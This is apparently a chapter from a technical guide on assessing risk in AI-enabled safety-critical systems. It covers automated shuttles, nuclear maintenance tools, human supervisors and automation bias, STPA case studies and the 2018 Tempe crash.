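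The risk of death depends on the person's age and which part of the vehicle hits them, among other things, so it does not simply rise by a factor of 25. The shuttle's mass also matters less than the formula implies. At the same speed, a 6-tonne shuttle has twice the energy of a 3-tonne one, but both are so much heavier than a pedestrian that the first blow would be nearly the same. Mass matters more if the shuttle pins someone against a wall or runs over them, which can be fatal even at 10 km/h.

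Leaving those cases aside, an assessor might rate a missed pedestrian as follows:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult at the hospital entrance, 10 km/h | S1 | E4 | C1 | Quality management |
| Patient with a walking frame at the hospital entrance, 10 km/h | S2 | E3 | C3 | ASIL B |
| Pedestrian on the public road, 50 km/h | S3 | E3 | C3 | ASIL C |

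People step in front of the shuttle more often at the hospital than on the road, yet the road has the stricter requirement. The patient with the walking frame may be unable to move aside in 5 seconds, and even a fall at low speed could break a hip. An assessor who considered only healthy adults would conclude that the slow shuttle needs no special safety measures. The athlete whom Toyota's shuttle struck in Tokyo was visually impaired, so the usual assumption that a pedestrian will see a slow vehicle and step back did not hold for him.

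### Platform edge doors

A change in the surroundings can reduce risk as much as a better model. Schnitzer and colleagues give no figures for their example of platform edge doors, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose a person is on the track in front of an arriving driverless train once in 100,000 arrivals, and the train's detector misses 1% of such people. The train then fails to detect someone once in 10 million arrivals. If platform doors keep 98% of these people off the track, the figure falls to once in 500 million. Without doors, the developers would have to cut the detector's miss rate from 1% to 0.02% to achieve the same result.

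The platform doors change only the exposure. A person who gets onto the track is in as much danger as before, and may find it harder to climb back. The doors don't protect track workers between stations. They create a new hazard, since someone could get trapped between the doors and the train. They may also affect the detector, for example if it classifies reflections in the glass as people.

The lower risk also depends on the doors working. The operator needs a rule for when a door is stuck open, such as requiring arriving trains to enter at walking pace.

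### Turbine maintenance and indirect effects

Some affected objects have no direct connection to the AI component. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data from the turbine plant of a nuclear power station to determine whether some maintenance can be reduced. With less maintenance, the turbine may trip (shut down automatically) more often without good reason. Turbine trips can cause the reactor to trip, and each reactor trip places a demand on the safety systems. The tool can therefore affect the safety systems indirectly, even though it appears to belong in region 1 because the turbine is not a safety system. Level C of TR 5469 involves the same kind of indirect effect.

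Suppose the turbine used to trip once every two years and now trips once a year, and that 80% of turbine trips also trip the reactor. Demands on the safety systems then rise from 0.4 to 0.8 a year. If the chance of failure on each demand stays the same, the safety systems will fail on demand about twice as many times a year, even though nobody has changed them.

Engineers could check every one of the tool's recommendations and still miss their combined effect. If each postponed job raises the rate of turbine trips by 1%, an engineer may reasonably approve each one, but 70 approvals double the rate, because 1.01^70 is about 2. Someone has to review the total as well as the individual jobs. Waiting for results is a poor substitute for this review. Even a plant that averages one trip a year has a 37% chance of having none in a given year, so a first year without trips is weak evidence that the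 postponements are safe.

The US nuclear industry was tracing this kind of effect long before it considered AI. The NRC's maintenance rule requires plants to monitor all safety-related equipment and some other equipment, including anything whose failure could trip the reactor or set off a safety system (NRC, 1997). The NRC's *Operating Reactor Maintenance Effectiveness* lists fewer reactor trips and fewer unnecessary demands on safety systems among the rule's aims. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015) lists the turbine and generator among the equipment whose failure can cause a trip. An American plant that used the AI tool would therefore already have a reason to watch for the tool's effects on the reactor. The rule could change, because it is in one of the eight parts of the regulations that the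 NRC proposed to amend in July 2026, as Power Magazine reported.

To find indirect effects, an assessor can start from an output and keep asking what would happen more often, less often or later because of it. The path from output to effect may follow a control signal or a power supply, or it may be purely physical. One of the guideline's examples is a heating pipe that runs above a safety-related electrical panel and would affect it only by leaking. An output can also have indirect effects by changing what people believe. Saltini points out that AI outside the command system for nuclear weapons can still influence decisions about their use, for example if leaders act on its analysis of an adversary's movements.

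### When to stop tracing

Almost any path of effects can be traced indefinitely. A reactor trip takes a large power station off the grid, which might affect electricity prices, factories and eventually almost anyone. The Nuclear Energy Institute limits how far plants have to trace these effects. Plants need to consider electrical equipment only as far as the first connection with the outside grid, and they can leave out equipment if both analysis and operating experience show that backups make a reactor trip implausible. They don't have to search for hypothetical failures that have never happened at their own plant or a similar one, but they must include failures that their existing safety analyses have identified.

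The first two are reasonable for AI as well, but relying on past failures is risky because past experience comes from a plant with the old maintenance schedule. Yearly servicing may be the reason a valve has never failed, and the AI tool may propose cutting that servicing.

A better rule for AI is to keep tracing the effects as long as the output could noticeably change how often the next event happens or how serious it is. The assessor can stop where an independent safeguard already covers the change, or where someone else's assessment takes over, and should record the reason. For the turbine, the assessor should go at least as far as the reactor's safety systems, because the demands on them double. On the electrical side, the assessor can stop at the grid, since grid operators already plan for the sudden loss of a large power station. That reason would fail if ten stations used the same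 tool and it postponed the same job at all of them, because several might then trip in the same week.

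## The human interface

Operators of AI-enabled systems often name a person as the safeguard against the model's errors. That person depends on displays, alarms and controls, and has to complete several steps in order. If the shuttle's detector misses a man, the remote supervisor has to notice him, understand that the shuttle will not brake by itself, decide to intervene and press the right button while there is still room to stop.

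### The supervisor's two seconds

An assessor can assign each step a time and ask how the step might fail. The times here are illustrative and add up to the 2 seconds the supervisor needed in the earlier example.

| Step | How it can fail | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the control room | The picture freezes. | 0.3 s |
| Notice | The supervisor is looking at another shuttle. | 0.5 s |
| Understand | The supervisor sees the man but expects the shuttle to brake. | 0.5 s |
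| Decide | The supervisor hesitates, because a hard stop may throw a passenger to the floor. | 0.3 s |
| Act | The supervisor presses the stop button for the wrong shuttle. | 0.2 s |
| Command reaches the brakes | The radio link drops out. | 0.2 s |

The supervisor has less time than the time to collision, because braking also takes distance. For a man d metres ahead, the time left before the brakes have to engage is:

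t = d/v − v/(2a)

If the shuttle is travelling at its full speed v of 10 metres per second and its braking rate a is 5 metres per second squared, the second term is 1 second. A man 40 metres ahead is 4 seconds from a collision, so the supervisor has 3 seconds to respond and needs 2. At 30 metres the supervisor has exactly 2 seconds, and at 20 metres only 1, which is not enough.

Understanding is harder than the table suggests. The shuttle normally brakes for pedestrians without help, and a supervisor who stopped it whenever someone stood 40 metres ahead would ruin the service. But the detector may report the man as late as 15 metres away, and the brakes then engage at 10 metres. A supervisor who waits for the shuttle to brake will learn of the error 1 second before the collision, too late to prevent it. A screen that marks detected people would help, because a missing mark reveals the error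 sooner. But if the marks normally appear at 30 metres, the supervisor still has only just enough time to act.

The more screens a supervisor has to watch, the less likely they are to notice the man in time. Suppose he becomes visible at 60 metres. The supervisor then has 3 seconds to look at the right screen before the gap closes to 30 metres. If they look at each screen in turn for 3 seconds, the chance of seeing him in time is at best 100% with two shuttles, 50% with four and 33% with six. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways to control automated vehicles remotely at road works, reports a similar pattern. When operators had four requests at once, they left requests waiting longest and differed most in how well they coped. A path-planning interface seemed to let one person handle more vehicles.

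Two seconds is also optimistic compared with the times measured in a real trial. *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports a Newcastle University trial with remote drivers of a 40-tonne automated lorry in north-east England. Measured from the lorry's request for help, drivers who had been watching the screens took an average of 2.9 seconds to first move or speak and 6.1 seconds to act on a decision. Drivers who had been reading on a tablet took 8.2 and 10.3 seconds. At full speed, the shuttle travels 61 metres in 6.1 seconds.

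These drivers were making a more complicated decision than an emergency stop, and few fully trained drivers were available for the study. But the lorry alerted them, which gave them an advantage over the shuttle's supervisor, who gets no alert when the detector misses someone.

Averages also hide slow responses. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies of how long drivers inside a vehicle take to resume control. The overall mean is 2.7 seconds, but the means of individual studies range from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. An assessor should therefore base the time budget on the slowest responses that are reasonably likely.

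A person can also make a mistake when there is plenty of time. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo driverless car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which reports preliminary findings by the NTSB, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The agent's answer caused the stopped car to start moving again. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

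### Over-reliance, under-reliance and loss of skill

Over-reliance means following an AI component's output without checking it enough. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people may stop monitoring a system that usually works well, until the human is "no longer an effective backup". They contrast this with today's reactor operators, who readily notice when something is wrong because they can memorise the logic circuits and compare instruments. A better model can make over-reliance worse. The supervisor stays alert if the shuttle's detector misses someone every week, but may never have seen a miss if one happens only once in three years.

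People also check an AI system's output less when checking is difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that users defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently.

Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which people ignore correct outputs. False alarms are an obvious cause. Suppose the control room gets one false alarm an hour and one real alarm every 500 hours. A supervisor who dismisses all alarms unread will be right about 99.8% of them.

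Under-reliance may also explain the results of a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians who had access may have rejected good advice, or they may have presented the cases to the model less effectively than the researchers did.

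Loss of skill takes longer to appear. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that treats it as a long-term risk, because doctors who rely on AI get fewer chances to practise diagnosis. The shuttle's supervisors may start out as experienced bus drivers and slowly get worse at predicting what pedestrians will do. An hour-long experiment cannot measure this, but an assessor can ask how often supervisors drive or practise without the AI, and whether the operator tests them. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI supports.

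### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

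| Performance of the combination | g |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

AI therefore helped people on average, but the combination did worse than simply using whichever was better. The results varied widely between experiments.

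Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of one research team that used the same experimental design for two tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 81%, while the two together reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, and the two together reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

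If people and the AI made their errors independently, at least one of them was right for 1 − 0.19 × 0.27 = 95% of the birds and 1 − 0.45 × 0.27 = 88% of the reviews, which are rough upper limits on their combined accuracy. Participants achieved most of the possible gain with the birds, but with the reviews their changes to the AI's answers lowered accuracy overall. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would be a problem for oversight, because companies often adopt a model for tasks it does better than their staff.

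The same team updated the work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this may reflect other features of those experiments. The researchers also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work.

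Even so, an assessor cannot tell from an average score whether a supervisor catches the rare error that kills someone. Experiments in which researchers deliberately give professionals wrong advice are more relevant to that question.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

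Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

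*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiment had no readings without a suggestion, so part of each gap may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones.

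*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below the baseline. A human-AI combination can therefore perform well on average and still offer little protection when the model is wrong.

None of these experiments reproduces the supervisor's job. The advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and half of the flawed group's cases, far more often than anyone would accept from a deployed product. People may be even less suspicious of a system that almost never errs. But participants judging fictional cases may also be less careful than doctors treating real patients.

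### Displays, alarms, training and handover

A better display can recover some of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating was the average of three other language models' judgements, so if they all shared ChatGPT's error, the light would probably be green.

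Explanations are less dependable. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, reports that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in 2026 they found larger gains over people working alone when the AI provided explanations. An assessor should ask for a test of the particular explanation that includes wrong outputs.

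Alarms can direct people's attention and also help them judge when to leave a system alone. In *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell gave remote operators a timer for stationary vehicles and an alert after 10 seconds. However, operators who learn to wait for such an alert may react late when a vehicle needs help sooner.

Training improves some skills. Remote drivers in Las Vegas braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience, according to *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025). But the physicians in Pakistan were trained to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still misled them. Training with realistic, unannounced errors would be closer to what a supervisor needs.

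Handover rules cover who is in control, how control passes and what happens if nobody takes it. In studies cited by *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers inside a vehicle reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning before a handover and most safely with 7, but understood the situation best with 16 to 30. A fast reaction is therefore weak evidence that the driver understands the situation.

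The rule also needs a safe outcome if the person does not respond. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car that gives a sleeping driver 30 seconds' warning, with a tone every 5 seconds and then a continuous one, before it stops by itself. The shuttle could slow to 2 metres per second as soon as it requests help and stop after 10 seconds without an answer. If it braked at 5 metres per second squared, it would travel about 26 metres in those 10 seconds, compared with 100 metres if it did not slow down.

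The system also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC ask when and how a person who has intervened can do this. For the shuttle, the supervisor might have to confirm that the lane is clear, and the vehicle controller might keep the shuttle stopped while the radar detects an object ahead. A mistaken confirmation from the supervisor, like the agent's mistaken "No" in Austin, would then not be enough to cause a collision.

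### The proposal for a missing variable

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) argue in *The Missing Variable* that existing risk evaluation overlooks how well people, technology and organisation fit together. They reviewed general risk standards, a risk textbook and several methods for AI, and found no risk equation with an explicit term for this fit. Methods such as STPA help assessors find problems with the fit but do not include them in the risk estimate.

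Their starting point is a standard definition of risk as a set of scenarios sᵢ, each with a likelihood fᵢ and consequences cᵢ. They add a variable for "socio-technical alignment", STA:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher value increases it. STA depends on three scores: one for the technology (for example, how well it communicates its limits), one for the operators (for example, their competence and trust) and one for the organisation (for example, its safety culture and training). All three have to be good for STA to fall below 1.

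Flehmig and colleagues illustrate this with a system that loads liquid hydrogen as ship's fuel. An AI component predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Engineers then add a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. A conventional calculation would normally show lower risk, because the AI misses fewer leaks. But they argue that the additions could also increase risk if nobody explains the monitor to the operators, or if its output conflicts with the AI's and the procedures do not specify which to trust.

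The argument is sound, but the STA variable is far from usable. Flehmig and colleagues calculate no STA value for either design, do not say how to combine the three scores, and acknowledge that the case study is not a formal validation. They also describe their literature review as targeted rather than exhaustive, and accept that the conventional equation can include these effects implicitly.

The limit of 2 is also a problem. Suppose the shuttle's operator doubles the number of screens, and the supervisor's chance of missing the man rises from 10% to 50%. Collisions that only the supervisor could have prevented become five times as frequent, but STA can at most double the risk. It would be clearer to change the supervisor's probability of failure directly, as human reliability analysts in the nuclear industry already do for factors such as training and stress. For now, the three scores are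 most useful as a list of questions to ask before estimating that probability.

### Whether a supervisor counts as an independent safeguard

An assessor should not count a human supervisor as an independent safeguard by default. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers were wrong 18% of the time when the suggestion was right and 55% of the time when it was wrong, so they failed more often when a safeguard was needed. An independent safeguard would fail at about the same rate in both situations.

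An assessor can give a supervisor partial credit for catching a particular kind of error, but needs evidence that the supervisor has a separate source of information, enough time and the authority to intervene. If the shuttle's supervisor watches video from the camera the detector uses, mud on the lens will obscure the view for both. It also helps if the supervisor forms a judgement before seeing the AI's output.

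The strongest evidence would come from a test in the real control room, with the usual number of screens and throughout the shift. The operator could insert simulated scenes in which the detector misses someone, without warning the supervisor, and count how often the stop command arrives in time. If it arrived in time in all 30 of 30 scenes, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 10%, but only for errors, workloads and speeds like those in the test.

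Without such a test, the assessor should not rely on the supervisor to stop a shuttle travelling at full speed. Relying on the supervisor is easier to justify for slower tasks, such as withdrawing a shuttle whose radar brake reports a fault, because the supervisor has minutes to act and information that does not depend on the detector.

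## The surrounding controls

The supervisor, the radar brake, the vehicle controller and the operating company's rules are all controls that limit or correct what the shuttle's AI detector does. An assessor who checks them one at a time could miss how they depend on one another. For example, dispatchers cannot follow a rule against running a shuttle without a working radar brake if they cannot see when a brake is out of service.

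System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for examining such dependencies. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed the underlying theory of accidents in the early 2000s and later developed STPA with John Thomas. Older methods such as fault trees mostly trace how component failures lead to an accident. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so the analyst looks for commands that could lead to harm even when every component works as designed. The method has four steps, which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon describe in *From Silos to Systems* (2024):

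1. Identify the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the system boundary.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what.
3. Find the commands that could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out why each of those commands might occur.

The analyst then turns the results into safety requirements, and repeats the steps as the design changes.

### Losses, hazards and the control diagram

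The most serious loss for the shuttle is death or injury. Others are damage to property and missed hospital appointments when the service stops. Three hazards could lead to these losses:

- **H1:** The shuttle is too close to a person or object ahead to stop in time.
- **H2:** The shuttle brakes more sharply than standing passengers can withstand.
- **H3:** The shuttle is stationary where another vehicle could hit it, such as on a level crossing.

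The control diagram consists of loops. A *controller* is a person, organisation or device that gives commands, and a *controlled process* is whatever receives them. *Feedback* is the information that comes back to the controller. Each controller also has a *process model*, its working picture of the process and the surroundings. A person's process model is what they believe about the situation, while the vehicle controller's is a set of stored values, such as "speed: 10 metres per second" and "danger zone: clear".

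| Controller | Controlled process | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Supervisors and fleet | Rules, staffing, permission to run | Incident reports, maintenance records |
| Supervisor | Vehicle controller | Stop, resume | Video, vehicle status |
| Vehicle controller | Brakes | Apply, release | Wheel speed, stop signal from the zone check |
| Radar brake | Brakes | Apply | Distance to the nearest solid object |

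Here the person detector and the zone check only provide feedback to the vehicle controller, which decides whether to brake. Another analyst might draw the zone check as a controller, because its stop signal normally leads to braking.

The diagram also shows that two controllers command the same brakes, so the radar brake must be able to override the vehicle controller.

### Four kinds of unsafe brake command

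An analyst describes an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because most commands are dangerous only in some situations.

| Kind of error | What the vehicle controller does | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Command not given | It does not apply the brakes when a person is in the danger zone. | H1 |
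| Command given | It applies the brakes at full strength when the lane is clear and passengers are standing. | H2 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It applies the brakes only when a person is less than 10 metres ahead and the shuttle is at full speed. | H1 |
| Stopped too soon | It releases the brakes while the shuttle is still moving towards a person. | H1 |
| Applied too long | It keeps the brakes on after the shuttle has stopped on a level crossing. | H3 |

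In STPA, the last two rows are one kind. The first row covers the man in the dark coat, whom the detector never finds. An assessor could easily overlook the fourth row, because the detector has found the person and the shuttle has started to brake. The shuttle would pass a test that checked only whether braking began.

### From a mistaken picture to a requirement

The fourth step is to find the *loss scenarios*, the circumstances that could produce an unsafe command. In one scenario for releasing the brakes too soon, a man crosses the lane while the radar brake is out of service. The detector reports him, and the brakes engage when he is 12 metres away. One second later, the shuttle has slowed from 10 to 5 metres per second and is 4.5 metres from him. It needs only another 2.5 metres to stop.

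The man then crouches to pick up his keys. The detector was trained on few images of crouching people and misses him in five consecutive images. The stop signal disappears for half a second, so the vehicle controller releases the brakes. The shuttle rolls 2.5 metres, brakes again with 2 metres left, and hits him at about 2.2 metres per second.

The vehicle controller worked as programmed, but its process model was wrong. It recorded the danger zone as clear whenever the stop signal was absent, although a missing signal means only that the detector has not reported anyone there. Testing the detector alone would show a short run of misses, and testing the vehicle controller alone would show no fault.

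A correct command can also fail to take effect. Crombie and Byrne's (2023) slides, *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, list 21 ways a control loop can go wrong. These include the four kinds of unsafe control action, a command that never reaches the equipment, and a process that responds without a command.

For the crouching man, the engineers could write this requirement:

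> Once the vehicle controller has begun to brake for a person, it shall keep braking until the shuttle is stationary. It shall not release the brakes until the danger zone has been clear for 3 seconds.

They can test it with a dummy that drops out of view during braking. A second requirement could make the detector send a "nobody found" message for every image in which it finds nobody, and make the vehicle controller treat a missing message as unknown instead of clear. That would help if the detector crashed or a cable broke, but it would not help the crouching man, because the detector would wrongly send "nobody found".

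The analyst also has to check whether the new requirement creates other hazards. A shuttle that always brakes to a standstill after a false alarm will make more passengers fall (H2), and it may stop on a level crossing (H3). The engineers might allow gentler braking once the person is out of view, if there is still room to stop. Each requirement is linked to a scenario, a command and a hazard, so anyone who later wants to remove it can see what it was for.

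### Text-to-image models

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems: an alarm for sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and platforms that generate images from text. Their adaptation, PHASE, keeps the four steps but changes how analysts apply them. Losses can include harm to privacy and creative diversity as well as injury. An AI component can be a controller in one situation and a controlled process in another. Loss scenarios also include changes in a model's abilities, for example when an update adds a capability that existing safeguards do not cover.

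For the text-to-image case, the researchers interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, including developers and artists. They then analysed three stages separately: preparing the training data, combining several models into a public demonstration, and using the demonstration to draw storyboards.

The first stage had 22 unsafe control actions, many of them between the team that sets the ethical and legal requirements for the data and the team that builds the product. If the first team has too many projects to review, its requirements may arrive late, and the product team may use filters left over from another project. The training data could then contain harmful images or leave out some groups of people. Testing the finished model might reveal the harmful images, but not that the review team was overloaded.

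The second stage had 16 unsafe control actions. The demonstration contained the image model, a filter for users' text and a filter for finished images. The product team received no feedback from the image filter, so they might not find out if it blocked harmless pictures. The researchers also identified the hazard that filters based on English words could influence how the language changes, which they believed nobody had reported before.

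Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards against earlier research and with experts, but they did not test whether acting on the findings reduced harm. They had also used text-to-image models to compare STPA with FMEA, an older method that starts from component failures. They judged STPA more structured and better at finding hazards that arise from how a company organises development. That judgement would be more convincing if an independent team reached it too, since these researchers later built their guideline on STPA.

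### A drone trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. It often produces a single neural network that makes every decision, so an analyst cannot draw separate controllers for navigation and obstacle avoidance. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the agent's mission into phases and tests each one separately.

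Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and one of the hazards is that it comes closer. The phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, the researchers wrote one unsafe control action of each kind, such as avoiding a tree too late or not strongly enough. They then tested the drone at different wind speeds:

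| Wind, in metres per second | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

In still air, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 runs, but it came closer than the minimum separation. With a cluster of three trees, it succeeded in 90% of runs. The researchers attributed most of the failures to avoidance that was too weak or, in wind, sometimes too strong.

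Their conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training, is too generous. The drone had already entered a state they had defined as hazardous in still air, and it failed in 5% of runs at the proposed wind limit. By the rule of three, even 20 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 15%.

Engineers could have run the wind test without STPA. The method contributed more in still air, where a tester who counted only successful flights would have missed that the drone broke the separation limit. Senczyszyn and colleagues planned to retrain the drone in stronger winds and penalise it for flying too close to obstacles, but they do not report the results. They also did not compare their method with another on the same drone, so their claim that it could find problems that standard evaluation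 misses is plausible but unproven.

### A robot that supports patients during mammography

Some patients cannot hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray, and staff cannot support them during the exposure because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a prototype robot that uses two arms to hold the patient. Radiographers, engineers and patient representatives first helped map the procedure as eight steps, from starting the robot to releasing the patient.

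The researchers then used SHARD for technical and procedural faults, examining each step for an action that is missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They used STPA only for the actions of the radiographer and the patient. For example, a radiographer might trigger the X-ray before checking that the patient is steady, or a patient might move before the robot has returned to its resting position. The steps with the most such errors included finding the patient's posture and moving the arms.

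Originally, the robot had to respond to a radiographer's command in less than a second. The SHARD analysis showed that a fast response could be dangerous if the patient was not ready. Under the revised requirement, the robot carries out a command only after it has started up properly, found a valid posture and confirmed that the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies from then on. Another new requirement makes the robot wait for the patient to settle after each change of posture. These rules are more dependable than training patients, who may meet the robot only once every three years.

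The study does not show which method is better, because each was used for a different task. Stefanakos and colleagues report that many hazards came from bad timing and misunderstandings rather than component failures. This is partly because they used STPA only for people's actions. The prototype had been tried on a mannequin and a member of the research team, so there was no clinical evidence that the new requirements prevent injuries.

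### A system that searches reports for risks

Crombie and Byrne analysed a language-processing system at The Aerospace Corporation, where they work. Managers write weekly reports about their customers' projects. One model marks passages with a negative tone as possible risks, and another compares these risks across customers. If two customers' risks are at least 65% similar, the system sends them to a person for review.

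The first hazard on the list occurs before either model runs, when managers leave bad news out of their reports. Even accurate models cannot find a risk that nobody wrote down. The proposed control is guidance from the chief engineer's office that encourages managers to report problems. The number and source of negative items serve as feedback. Another control requires developers to keep tuning the models until false alarms are within a set limit.

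The analysis covered 13 control structures and produced over 100 proposed mitigations. Many are organisational, such as peer review, staffing and maintenance plans, while others concern the choice of training data and monitoring of the models' inputs. The slides do not show how many the company adopted, or whether another method would have produced a similar list.

The number of scenarios is also less informative than it looks. Crombie and Byrne report 69 loss scenarios connected with unsafe control actions, but the categories they list add up to 83. Of these, 39 come from writing three scenarios for each of the 13 structures, so the count depends on the analysts' template as well as the system.

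### The Tempe crash, second by second

STPA can also help organise what investigators learn after an accident. After the 2018 crash in Tempe, the NTSB examined the automated driving system, the operator, the company and the state's oversight. Most of this timeline comes from the NTSB's report, but the entries for 1.5 and 0.2 seconds, and the speed at 1.2 seconds, come from *Blind Spot*, a newsletter summary.

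| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 seconds | The driving system detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | It changed its classification several times and never correctly predicted her path. |
| 1.5 seconds | It planned to swerve around her as if she were a stationary object, but soon abandoned the plan. |
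| 1.2 seconds | It determined that a collision was imminent. The car was travelling at 40 mph. |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 seconds | The driving system alerted the operator that it was slowing down. |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer left. |
| Impact | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. |

At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 110 metres away, so a correct prediction would have left plenty of room to stop. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 21 metres away, and braking alone probably could not have prevented the collision. However, if the brakes had engaged after 0.2 seconds and slowed the car at 7 metres per second squared, an illustrative figure for hard braking, the car would have hit her at about 19 mph instead of 39. Uber's restrictions on emergency braking ruled out braking this way.

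### Which part each finding belongs to

| Finding | Part | Connection with other parts |
|---|---|---|
| The driving system did not classify the pedestrian correctly or predict her path. | Model | None needed to describe the error |
| The system delayed braking and would not brake hard just to soften a collision. | Outputs | The design relied on the operator to intervene. |
| Uber deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. | Surrounding controls | This removed a backup for both the driving system and the operator. |
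| The operator was watching her phone. | Human interface | She was the last remaining backup. |
| Uber removed the second operator and rarely checked what operators were doing. | Surrounding controls | Uber did not know whether its last backup was working. |
| The pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and drugs may have impaired her judgement. | Affected objects | The driving system could not predict the path of someone crossing there. |
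| Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests. | Surrounding controls | The state did not require a review of Uber's safeguards before testing. |

Only the first finding describes an error that an assessor could have found by testing the driving software alone. The braking design might have been tolerable with an attentive operator or with Volvo's braking system on. Relying on a single operator might also have been easier to justify with that system on. Each decision made the others more dangerous.

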